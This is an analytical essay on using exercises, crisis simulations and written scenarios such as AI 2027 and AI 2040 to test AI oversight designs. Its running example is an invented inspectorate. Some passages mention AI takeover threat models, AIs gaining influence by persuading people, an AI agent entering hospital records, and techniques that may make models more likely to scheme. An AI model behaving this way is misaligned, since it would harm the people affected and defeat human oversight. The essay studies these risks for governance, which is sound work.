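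*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gaps among people closer to real decisions. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials who played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake.

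The officials had no agreed threshold at which AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing when they needed to respond. They also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and weights that anyone could download. The government then lost even the influence it had over FlowGPT's developer.

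The missing threshold is the most solid of these findings because it doesn't depend on whether FlowGPT is realistic. Officials can check whether their crisis plans contain such a threshold and write one if they don't, but they can't use the exercise to decide where to set it. The recommendation that governments build their own capacity to evaluate AI deserves slightly more caution because one of the organisers, the UK institute, does that work itself.

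Still, the inspectorate's 72-hour rule would produce the kind of evidence that the officials found inadequate, because a developer would be reporting on its own failure. If none of the 40 staff can test the model, the minister will know only what the company chooses to disclose. The open model is an even harder case for the design, because its developer may never have applied for a licence and can't recall the copies.

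Players in other RAND exercises have asked for different remedies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants on the accidental release of a virus created with AI. The players' top priority was biological surveillance and early warning, and they debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the groups that might misuse them. A licensing inspectorate would help mainly with restricting the models.

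In another scenario, players took the roles of business and civil society leaders (Society Speaks, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario*, 2026). Cibralic, Predd and Girven argue in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (2026) that large customers, investors and insurers could demand evidence of safety, which might reduce the inspectorate's work. They drew on five RAND exercises, interviews and published research, so it is hard to know how much of the argument came from the games.

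### Who decides what the AI can do?

The organisers of a game about future AI have to invent the abilities of its most important actor, whereas players in a game about a strike know roughly what a union can do. Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence and that a real one would have made better plans. But facilitators can also give an AI powers that real AIs may never have. In Optimal China, AIs gained much of their influence by persuading people, and the person who described the game doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive.

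Longer games have the same problem. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a player says they learned about as much from an AI game that took an hour and a half as from the AI Futures exercise, which took more than six hours. In both, the player felt that the game master's quick, ad hoc decisions limited the response to creative strategies.

RAND sets its scenarios only 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that technology and world politics have otherwise hardly changed. This keeps the setting familiar to officials, but it can make the defenders look too weak. If AI agents become good enough to take over factories, then companies and governments will probably also have much better AI for finding and stopping them, and a scenario that improves only the attacker leaves this out.

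In Intelligence Rising, AI advanced faster than the designers' own median estimates because they wanted players to consider that possibility. The faster pace turned out to be more accurate. But the game focused on large companies and gave start-ups only a minor role, while in reality start-ups went on to develop many of the most innovative systems. An inspectorate planned using the game would have had about the right schedule but would have paid too little attention to start-ups.

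### Players who already agree

At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are especially concerned about AI risks. Such players' knowledge of the subject makes their moves more realistic in some ways. But they also share similar ideas about what advanced AI will do and why it is dangerous, so running more games with similar players won't show whether those ideas are right.

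Most of the players were from Europe and North America, and many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. This weakens the evidence for one of the more surprising patterns in the games, that China acted more consistently than the United States to reduce catastrophic risks. The pattern may reflect what Western players believe about China or dislike about American politics.

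RAND recruited a wider range of people, but not as wide as the job titles in its scenarios suggest. By Smith and colleagues' participant counts, 33 of the 50 players in the Robot Insurgency runs were analysts from RAND or other organisations. The other 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom played in the same run.

Players' beliefs may influence their advice more than their job titles do. In Two Moonshots, players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. An organiser could therefore change the committee's advice by inviting different players. Asking players for their views beforehand and publishing the answers with the results would at least let readers see this influence.

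### Testing the text of a rule

Auracelle AI Governance Labs and Bath Spa University want to use games to test the rules themselves. They presented the idea in July 2026 at a session of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Players from governments, companies, universities, civil society and the military take part at different times and from different time zones. They test whether a treaty clause or regulation "holds" under pressure from opponents, quarrels between allies and sudden shocks.

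The session description's claim that "no equivalent methodology exists" is too strong, even counting only games. In 1999, New Zealand's electricity executives role-played the rules of a new market. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a 2020 classification of games designed to inform policy, which includes "alternative conditions" games that examine how different circumstances affect decisions. Their own game tests whether parties will keep a treaty, and makes cheating harder when the treaty has better verification.

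Auracelle's combination of features may still be new, and its focus on the wording of rules is useful. But the description says the session will advance the method by "empirically testing" it, and gives no results. It also doesn't define what it means for a clause to hold. A reporting rule can fail because developers break it, because they find a legal way around it, or because the inspectorate doesn't act on the reports. Each failure calls for a different change to the text. To show the method works, Auracelle could give the same clause to ten separate groups and publish how often they found the same weakness.

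### The inspectorate with and without its 72-hour rule

None of these exercises compared two versions of an oversight body that differed in a single rule. RAND made small changes between runs of Robot Insurgency to sharpen the discussion, not to measure the effect of each change. A controlled comparison is possible, and the 72-hour rule is a good rule to test because removing it leaves the rest of the inspectorate intact.

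Both versions keep the inspectorate's staff, its licensing rules and its maximum fine for breaking a licence or lying to an inspector. In version A, a developer must report serious incidents within 72 hours or face a fine. In version B, reporting is voluntary.

Eight people can play this game in two hours. Three play inspectors, one plays the minister, and four play a developer's chief executive, lawyer, head of safety and chief engineer. On the first day of the story, the engineer finds signs that one of the company's AI agents has entered a hospital's records system. The evidence is unclear, and the company is due to release a new model in a week. The players have private aims. The lawyer, for example, knows that a report could be used in court.

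The organisers decide everything else beforehand. The hospital notices something odd on day 10, and a journalist calls on day 20. Inspectors have a 5 percent chance per week of discovering the incident by themselves. The organisers draw the random numbers before play so that luck is the same in both versions. They assign groups to versions at random, but make sure each version has a similar mix of former regulators and company staff, and of opinions about AI risk. No group plays twice or hears about the other version.

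The game is better scored on whether the inspectors know enough within seven days to order the developer to shut down the agent than on the number of reports, because a rule that requires reports will almost certainly produce more of them. Someone who does not know which version a group played can judge whether the inspectors knew enough from notes that don't mention the rule.

The organisers should also measure how much work the rule creates for inspectors, by giving the developer some trivial faults and counting how many it reports. If each of the ten developers sent five reports a month and each report took an inspector two days, the reports would take 100 working days a month, or the time of about five of the 40 staff.

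Suppose inspectors learn enough in time in 40 percent of games without the rule and 70 percent with it. The organisers would need about 42 games of each version to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent level. Those 84 games would take 672 players and 1,344 player hours. That is a lot of time to test one rule, but slightly less than players spent in the 52 RAND runs that Girven counted.

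Another set of games could raise the weekly chance of discovery from 5 to 20 percent. Developers who expect the inspectors to find out anyway might report voluntarily, and then the rule would make less difference. If the result changes a lot, the value of the rule depends on how well inspectors find incidents, and games can't measure that.

A failure of the rule could be as useful to the drafters as a success. If developers in version A exploit the loophole by never "determining" that an incident has happened, the drafters could reword the rule to start the clock at the first reasonable suspicion and test that as a third version.

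## Did crisis exercises foresee how agencies coped with the real event?

RAND's AI exercises are too recent to compare with a real crisis of the kind they simulated. Emergency planners have a longer record. Three large exercises, one on a hurricane and two on pandemics, were each followed within four years by a disaster that closely resembled the scenario. One can check whether each problem found in the exercises appeared in the real event, and whether anyone had fixed it by then.

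### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, FEMA brought as many as 300 local, state and federal officials together in Louisiana for eight days to plan for a direct hit on New Orleans. In the scenario, a slow-moving storm called Pam pushes water over the levees and floods most of the city 10 to 20 feet deep. More than a million people evacuate and as many as 60,000 die.

Hurricane Katrina reached the coast on 29 August 2005. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), the record of a Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs hearing on the Pam exercise, lists problems that appeared in both the exercise and Katrina. Crowded shelters ran short of food and water, floods trapped thousands of people, and hospitals ran low on generator fuel. Two days before landfall, a FEMA briefing stated that Katrina's effects would exceed those in the exercise.

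The Senate's later report *Hurricane Katrina* put the death toll at more than 1,500, about a fortieth of Pam's maximum. This is only weak evidence against the exercise, because its planners had assumed a direct hit and Katrina passed about 15 miles east of New Orleans. But it is a reason not to treat a scenario's casualty figure as a forecast. Pam was much more accurate about which supplies would run out.

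Because FEMA had cut the exercise's budget, the state also dropped two important parts of the disaster, evacuation before the storm and the possibility that the levees would break. Water stops pouring over an intact levee when the surge falls, but it keeps flowing through a broken one. The Department of Homeland Security circulated a warning about a breach the night before the storm arrived, but three days after landfall President Bush said, "I don't think anyone anticipated the breach of the levees."

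Agencies did act on some of the findings. The Louisiana National Guard used what it had learned about distributing food and water, and the state health department used ideas from Pam for assessing people after their rescue. The rest of the planning stalled. Officials postponed a follow-up session from September 2004, and the main workshops resumed only in late July 2005, about five weeks before Katrina.

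The people with the most power to speed this up did not take part in the exercise. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that the director of FEMA, the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans were absent. An official told the Sun Journal (2005) that he was almost sure the report on the exercise never went to the White House.

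### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19 in Britain

Cygnus ran from 18 to 20 October 2016 and involved more than 950 people from 13 government departments, the health services, local emergency partnerships and six prisons. They acted out four meetings of COBR, the British government's crisis committee, set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. The virus was expected to affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 more deaths than normal.

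The main conclusion of Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) was that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. Hospitals and care services could not expand fast enough. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could look after them.

*Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), reports that when a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017, nobody referred to Cygnus's main conclusion. The committee did ask officials to consider keeping non-essential workers at home and other "more radical measures" against transmission. It also set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but the board's work plan omitted both subjects. The board lacked resources and did not meet for a year from November 2018, and the committee of ministers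 never met again.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. The exercise may therefore have reassured the government without much improving its preparedness.

The UK health department's *Annex A* gives a more favourable account, stating that the government accepted all 22 of Cygnus's recommendations and took forward actions on every one. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hallett, since the government could have taken actions forward without finishing them. In April 2018, two ministers wrote that the board had achieved a lot, but they also moved its completion date back by a year. The number of accepted recommendations is a poor measure of how many problems the government had solved by 2020.

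Britain had also never held an exercise on mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or lockdowns. Planners had practised for an influenza pandemic and for a limited coronavirus outbreak, but not for a coronavirus pandemic. Of the 13 key exercises from 2003 to 2018 in Hallett's timeline, five used SARS or MERS, which are both coronaviruses. The common explanation that planners expected influenza and forgot about coronaviruses is therefore only partly right.

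Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak in England, took place eight months before Cygnus. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or Public Health England considered the two exercises together and asked how to stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Local government could not have done so, because its national association did not learn of Alice until 2022.

The gap in Britain's preparations for mass quarantine was partly a failure to act rather than a failure of imagination. Earlier outbreaks and exercises had shown that it might be needed, and officials had begun studying how East Asian countries did it. The health department put that work on hold during a "workload prioritisation exercise", and it was still on hold in 2020.

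### Crimson Contagion and Covid-19 in the United States

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the Crimson Contagion exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019. Participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health bodies and 87 hospitals. Staff in more than 35 operations centres carried out their normal emergency jobs in response to invented events. In the scenario, a new influenza virus had spread from China and was forecast to kill 586,000 Americans.

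HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that the department was responsible for leading the response but could not order other federal agencies to act and had too little money to pay them for their help. The department would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or drugs, and other countries would be trying to buy the same goods. States did not know how to request supplies from the federal government.

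Much of this happened within months. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, describes widespread problems in obtaining and distributing protective equipment and tests. In March 2020, FEMA took over leadership of the response from HHS, although the exercise had assumed that FEMA would not lead.

HHS had little time to act on the findings. It had a draft report in October 2019 and a final one in January 2020, the month Covid-19 cases began to appear in the United States. HHS and FEMA officials told GAO that they had not been able to fix the problems before the pandemic. HHS also could not make some of the most important fixes itself, because only Congress could give it new legal powers and billions of dollars.

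Other problems did not come up in the exercise. HHS had not practised bringing Americans home during a pandemic, and when the first flight from Wuhan landed, its agencies were unsure who was in charge. The scenario began 47 days after the first American case. Cygnus also began in the seventh week of its pandemic, so players in both countries skipped the period when testing and tracing had the best chance of containing the disease.

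### Missed findings and ignored findings

When an exercise misses a problem, the next one needs a different scenario or different players. But when an exercise finds a problem and nobody fixes it, running another won't help unless somebody gets the money, authority and time to act. Hallett's criticism of Britain is mostly that it didn't fix the problems its exercises had found. She concludes that its governments concentrated on holding exercises and writing reports, and that the reports became an end in themselves.

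Some failures fit neither description well. Pam's organisers knew that evacuation mattered and left it out to save money. Such a gap can do harm if readers later assume that someone has dealt with the subject. The Senate committee asked whether Pam had given FEMA the impression that Louisiana had evacuation under control. Crimson Contagion exposed the right problems, but too late to fix some of them. Five months would have been enough to explain to states how to request supplies, but probably not to build mask factories.

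The exercises were better at finding flaws than at improving the response to the real event. Crimson Contagion did well at finding flaws and Cygnus did fairly well, but the three cases offer only a few small successes in improving the response, such as the National Guard's food deliveries.

### Scoring countries on paper

Researchers can also assess preparedness without an exercise. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms, and general political and economic risks. According to *Learning from the past*, a survey of spine surgeons during the pandemic, the index rated the United States among the "most prepared" countries.

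The Global Health Security (GHS) index did poorly in early comparisons with Covid-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a correlation of 0.31 between the index and deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a useful index should have shown a clearly negative correlation, with fewer deaths in better-prepared countries. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* states that the index failed this test in most published attempts.

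The result depended partly on when researchers measured it. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared major EU countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

Reported deaths are also a biased measure. Countries with good laboratories and records score well on the index and count more of their Covid-19 deaths. They also tend to have older populations, who were much more likely to die. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both biases in 183 countries in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*.

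They replaced reported deaths with estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number of deaths it would have had if each age group had died of Covid-19 at the American rate. A country with 20,000 excess deaths gets a ratio of 2 if its age structure would have produced 10,000 at American rates. The correlation with the index was 0.11 before the adjustment for age, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.39 afterwards.

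The association is real but not strong, accounting for only about 15 percent of the variation between countries. It also disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index. Their main analysis isn't a clean backtest because it used the 2021 edition, which came out after the pandemic had begun. They also ran a check with the 2019 edition.

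*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* made similar corrections in steps. The index had no clear relationship with reported death rates 300 days after a country's first case. After corrections for both reporting and age, a 10-point higher score was associated with about 10 percent fewer deaths, but the margin of error extended almost to no difference.

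Differences in wealth may explain part of this relationship. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries and also found fewer excess deaths in high-scoring countries in 2020 and 2021. When they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship was no longer statistically significant in most years. But splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect harder to detect, and Ledesma and colleagues still found a relationship after adjusting for income per person, so the question isn't settled.

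The index most likely reflects mainly how rich and well governed a country is. Of the items Ledesma and colleagues examined, government effectiveness had the strongest correlation with the adjusted death ratio, at −0.60. Having exercised response plans had a correlation of only −0.12, which could easily be chance. This doesn't show that exercises are useless, because a country can hold an exercise and ignore the results, as Britain largely did.

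The invented inspectorate would probably score well on a similar checklist for AI oversight if its country had honest courts and a capable civil service. But its drafters have to choose between two versions of the inspectorate in the same country, and they could not rely on the checklist to make that choice.

### Were these cases picked with hindsight?

Pam, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion are famous because similar real emergencies followed them. GAO counted 74 exercises on biological threats that involved several US federal agencies between 2009 and 2019. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of closely resembling the next real emergency, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 98 percent, even if the planners had no foresight.

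This objection applies least to the Hurricane Pam exercise, because its planners picked the scenario from a short list before Katrina. New Orleans had narrowly escaped a hurricane in 1998, and Louisiana asked for the exercise in 2000. According to the Sun Journal, federal experts ranked a direct hit on the city among the country's greatest dangers, close to a terrorist attack and a San Francisco earthquake.

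Hindsight also affects the evidence about ignored findings. When an agency handles a disaster badly, an inquiry follows, and investigators search the files for old warnings. If an agency fixes what an exercise found and then copes well, there may be no inquiry, and few people will hear about the exercise. The three cases therefore show that agencies can ignore sound findings, but not how often they do.

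A fair sample would start with a list of every exercise that a chosen set of agencies held over a fixed period, including those that no crisis followed. One group of researchers would record each exercise's findings without looking at later events. A second would list the problems in each real crisis without reading the exercise reports, and a third would match the two lists. The researchers could then calculate the share of real problems that the exercises had found and the share of findings that anyone had fixed.

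GAO has come closest to this. It listed the 74 exercises and analysed 19 reports in detail, 11 on exercises and eight on real outbreaks. It found 155 weaknesses that affected more than one agency. About two-thirds concerned coordination or information sharing, which were also common problems in the response to Covid-19.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 19 reports also covered anthrax attacks and animal diseases, and almost any large emergency involves some trouble with coordination. A better test would be whether the influenza exercises matched the problems of Covid-19 more closely than the anthrax exercises did. GAO also chose the 19 reports by judgement and did not check whether agencies had corrected each weakness.

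Missing records are another obstacle. GAO could get detailed information on only 42 of the 74 exercises, including 18 of the 24 on deliberate attacks but only four of the 13 on natural human diseases other than influenza, the category that includes Covid-19. Nobody appears to have assembled a fair sample, so there is no reliable figure for how often exercises predict real problems.

GAO's data give stronger evidence about what the exercises left out. Reports on 28 exercises named the abilities being tested, and none listed supply chain security. Few of these exercises tested logistics, though supply shortages became one of the main difficulties of 2020.

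### Exercises for a body with no staff

Many findings from the HHS and British health department exercises led to no action, even though both departments already had staff, budgets and ministers. Public Health England's report suggested that "appropriate organisations" review the lessons and decide whether to act. An exercise for the inspectorate would be worse placed, because the organisation that should act on the findings would not yet exist. The report might also arrive after the law had been written.

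In the Friday-night exercise, for example, the players might discover that the draft law lets inspectors suspend the developer's licence but not order a data centre to switch the model off. If one of the law's drafters is in the room, they can add that power to the next version. If the players find the gap two years after the law has passed, the inspectorate, like HHS in August 2019, will have a well-documented problem that only the legislature can solve.

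Drafters can fix many legal flaws almost at once in a body that doesn't exist yet, because rewriting a clause is much cheaper than building laboratories or finding thousands of hospital beds. This is an advantage over an established body. But drafters can't fund more staff themselves, so if the exercise shows that 40 are too few, someone from the finance ministry has to be there as well.

The drafters should not run the exercise themselves, since they may avoid scenarios that would expose weaknesses in their text. Outsiders can write the scenario, and the drafters can then answer each finding in writing, stating which clause they will change and when, or why they will change nothing. For findings that must wait until the inspectorate has staff, the law could require the inspectorate's first director to publish an answer within 90 days of taking office.

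The outsiders should also list what they have left out. One exercise might cover a licensed developer that reports an accident, and another a small unlicensed model. Both could go well without anyone testing a large model that spreads from an unlicensed developer, which would repeat the gap between Alice and Cygnus. The scenario should start before anyone knows that something has gone wrong, because an inspectorate that joins in the seventh week will never practise finding the problem.

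## Can a written scenario show that a design will fail?

Writing a scenario can expose a flaw in a governance design even before officials play through it. A writer who has to describe the day after an inspectorate suspends a licence may discover that the draft law doesn't cover what happens then.

Planners can use scenarios to test a design in two ways. They can ask how it would do in several different futures, or they can write out one future in which it succeeds and see how much that success depends on luck. The oil company Shell did both in the early 1970s.

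### Shell's three miracles

Pierre Wack, who led the work in Shell's London planning office, described it in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). The oil industry expected demand to keep growing fast and was building refineries and tankers to match. Wack's team wrote futures in which the producing countries limited supply and prices jumped. The team also wrote out the future most managers expected, and found that it required three "miracles" at once. Companies would have to discover improbably large oil fields. Countries that already earned more than they could spend would have to keep pumping. There could be no war or accident, because the industry would have almost no spare capacity.

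Wack's team presented this to Shell's managers in 1972. War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab producers cut supplies, and the oil price roughly quadrupled within months. By Wack's account, Shell realised sooner than its competitors that demand would grow more slowly, and built fewer refineries. But Wack was describing his own work, and companies misled by their scenarios have had less reason to publish accounts of them.

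Wack considered his team's first attempt a failure because it only combined obvious uncertainties, such as faster or slower economic growth. This gave managers a range of outcomes but no help in choosing between them. Modern AI scenarios often start in a similar way. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, built five scenarios from two variables: whether AI research becomes automated and speeds up or reaches a plateau, and whether one actor dominates or many compete. Each scenario has two possible endings.

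Such a set can still expose a weakness in the inspectorate. If progress is gradual and many companies compete, hundreds of them may sell specialised systems trained with less computing power than the licensing threshold. The drafters can see that the inspectorate should have the power to change the threshold without knowing how likely this future is. If progress is fast and one company dominates, the threshold works, but the company may be too important for any minister to fine.

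A design that does well in all five futures has been tested only against what the writers thought of. Consulting other groups helps less than it could, because scenario writers read each other's work. CFG, for example, sought advice from outside experts but also from existing scenario projects, including AI 2027.

### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, proposed a version of the second approach, which it calls scenario scrutiny. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal improves the world.

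The writer starts from a realistic present, adds the policy and repeatedly asks what happens next. At each step, the writer checks whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a company could profit by breaking a rule and doesn't, the writer has to explain why. The writer then changes assumptions one at a time, for example by making AI harder to control than expected, and sees whether the policy still works.

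The method looks for six kinds of weakness. The last column of the table applies them to the invented inspectorate.

| Weakness | The AI Futures Project's example | A version in the inspectorate's design |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to shared values with no content | "Democratic" development of AGI by many nations, with no account of how it would work | A duty to promote trustworthy AI that no inspector could enforce |
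| Bad analogies | Retraining workers for jobs that AI will also be able to do | Yearly inspections copied from factories, for models that change every few weeks |
| Unexamined consequences | Beating China to AGI without a plan for the following year | Suspending a licence without a plan for the hospitals that use the model |
| Actors who ignore their incentives | Countries that sign a treaty and don't look for a way out | Developers that report incidents when silence is cheaper |
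| Inconsistencies | A verified pause before the means of verifying it exist | Audits in the first month by experts who will take a year to recruit |
| Missing the main problem | Legal liability for a company whose AI may already be out of control | Licences for local developers when most of the danger comes from foreign models |

The example of the pause comes from the group's next scenario, in which the group wanted the United States and China to stop AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing, the group realised that neither country could check whether the other had stopped, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and made verification a higher priority in its real policy work.

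This gap is easy to confirm without believing the story, as is the missing crisis threshold in the European exercises. The repair is less certain because a writer can close a gap of several years with one sentence about a crash programme, so a reader should ask whether the programme could deliver in time.

The liability example shows how much a scenario's result can depend on the writer's fears. In the AI Futures Project's story, a company must choose between running an AI it may not control and losing its lead to a Chinese competitor, and liability law hardly affects the choice. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a different story, in which the courts still work and liability makes companies more careful. The group accepts this, and also that a modest policy need not solve the whole problem. It suggests that supporters of such a policy find a future in which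 the policy makes a difference, then ask how far that future departs from what they would normally expect.

The inspectorate is a modest policy in this sense. Its supporters might write a story in which an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records, the developer reports it on the second day, and inspectors stop the agent on the third. If the inspectors can stop the agent only when the developer's lawyers choose to report an incident nobody else noticed, the design depends on that choice.

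The AI Futures Project compares a story in which a policy succeeds to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. Customers should insist on seeing one, but they wouldn't hire every builder who has one.

### AI 2040, a plan written as a story

The largest application of the method is the AI Futures Project's own *AI 2040: Plan A*, which came out on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises its aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready when it arrives. The story is 90 pages long and has many supplements.

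*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a scenario in which an American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, inspectors from each country visit the other's sites, and everyone stops training new models. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of the computing power used for AI. Development resumes in 2030 under four principles: take the time that safety requires, publish almost all AI research, let many companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. Development stops again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, and resumes cautiously in 2040.

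Writing the scenario forced its authors to be specific about enforcement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, they estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because big data centres are hard to hide and chipmakers keep customer records. In the scenario, to discourage cheating, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize or destroy them.

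The authors do not expect any of this to happen. Hamamoto traces their odds to a supplement comparing the possible plans, in which five authors put the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15 percent. All five consider an almost unrestrained race more likely, at 25 to 50 percent. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, give 5 to 20 percent, but for the looser category of Plan A "or something like it".

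The agreement might also fail after the countries make it. According to the newsletter writer Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, AI 2040's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the 3 to 15 percent chance that the countries make the deal at all, this leaves only about a 2 to 8 percent chance that they make it and it stays in good condition for a decade.

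A low chance of adoption doesn't make a plan bad. Eli Lifland estimated that attempting Plan A would give a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by hostile AI, compared with 25 percent for the race. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better. However, Lifland helped write the plan, and the story itself adds no evidence for these judgements.

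### Assuming the politics

Friedman mainly objects that a stress test cannot "simply stipulate the political transformation" on which the policy depends. China and the United States may both fear uncontrolled AI and still find no deal that both would accept. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Friedman thinks these concessions would make the plan unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that protected America's lead as containment. Inspectors can detect a violation, but they can't give either government a reason to stay in the agreement as power shifts.

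He makes a similar point about what governments can do. In the story, the United States gains a Chinese ability to direct industry, and China gains an American openness to audits. He also reports that the project's own assessment rates much of the core verification work as not started or behind schedule, while the story moves from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. If so, the story correctly identifies what is missing but makes it too easy to achieve.

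Plan A recommends a plan and predicts what would follow if governments adopted it, but it doesn't predict that they will. Kokotajlo told Axios that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good" even to people who probably won't listen, and the blogger Zvi repeats the remark in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The story also gives China's leaders reasons to accept the plan. They worry about unemployment, uncontrollable AI, and what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first.

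The AI Futures Project concedes more on presentation. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of Plan A, complained that readers can't tell which events they should try to bring about and which the authors included for realism. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the authors wish they had separated the two more clearly, but consider the difficulty inherent in the format. It also says that several ideas they liked turned out to contradict other parts of the plan, so they had to choose.

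Friedman is right that AI 2040 can't show whether the two governments would agree, because their agreement is an assumption of the story. The story can still test what would happen after an agreement. The organisers of the tabletop version of Plan A made a similar assumption when they gave the United States a more worried and competent leadership than players expected. Whether such an assumption is harmless depends on whether the reader can make it true. A parliament can reasonably study a scenario that begins with the inspectorate's law already passed, since passing it is parliament's own decision, but an American official who reads AI 2040 can't decide for Beijing.

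The authors have since moved somewhat closer to Friedman, who wants to begin with narrow obligations and domestic laws. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

### Flaws that readers found

Because the plan is detailed, critics could object to particular steps. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that companies in the story must publish new algorithms, including ones that the international consortium then bans as too dangerous. A country that left the agreement could start using the banned techniques almost at once, and might have superintelligence within a week. Destroying the data centres in Canada and Mongolia would reduce that country's computing power, but everybody would still have the algorithms.

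Another criticism is more relevant to the inspectorate. Plan A has no global regulator, so each country's agency has to regulate its own companies. One reader replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement with a short scenario about such an agency. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI more pleasant to use, and a lenient Indian regulator approves. Academics write to tell the American agency that the model also seems smarter. The agency has 200 staff, because it started small and can't do much more than double in size in a year. It is busy with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that is harming fish.

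By the time the two regulators have talked, European and American companies have copied the technique. A month later, tests suggest that it may make models more likely to scheme. The agency takes another month to reach the president, who is busy with a war and the fish.

The reader concluded that regulators could not slow progress by more than half in this way, and that governments would do better to control chips and factories. The story doesn't establish that figure, or whether the agency's own AI assistants would let it work faster, a point on which the reader acknowledged others might disagree. But it does identify a possible failure that the inspectorate's drafters can check for by asking who would read an academic's warning, how soon, and whether that person could act without the minister.

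A few paragraphs were enough to reveal this problem, while Plan A took about a year to write. A ministry could ask ten people who dislike the inspectorate to each write one page on how it fails, then look for failures that several describe independently.

### How AI 2027 has done

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is the best available test of whether detailed AI scenarios come true. It was a forecast rather than a plan, and it gave dates and numbers for much of what it described. In its scenario, AI takes over all coding at the leading company in early 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year.

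In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the first part of its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It compared how fast each measure had moved with the forecast, so 100 percent means exactly on schedule. It estimated the overall pace at about 65 percent. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 percent, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power, and the project did not want that subject to dominate.

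The predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, while its authors estimated the real lead at zero to two months.

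In August 2026 the AI Futures Project (2026) raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of the increase may come from the choice of measures, since this version left out old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores. Still, being somewhat early is a good result for a forecast of such rapid change, and people who dismissed it as fantasy did worse.

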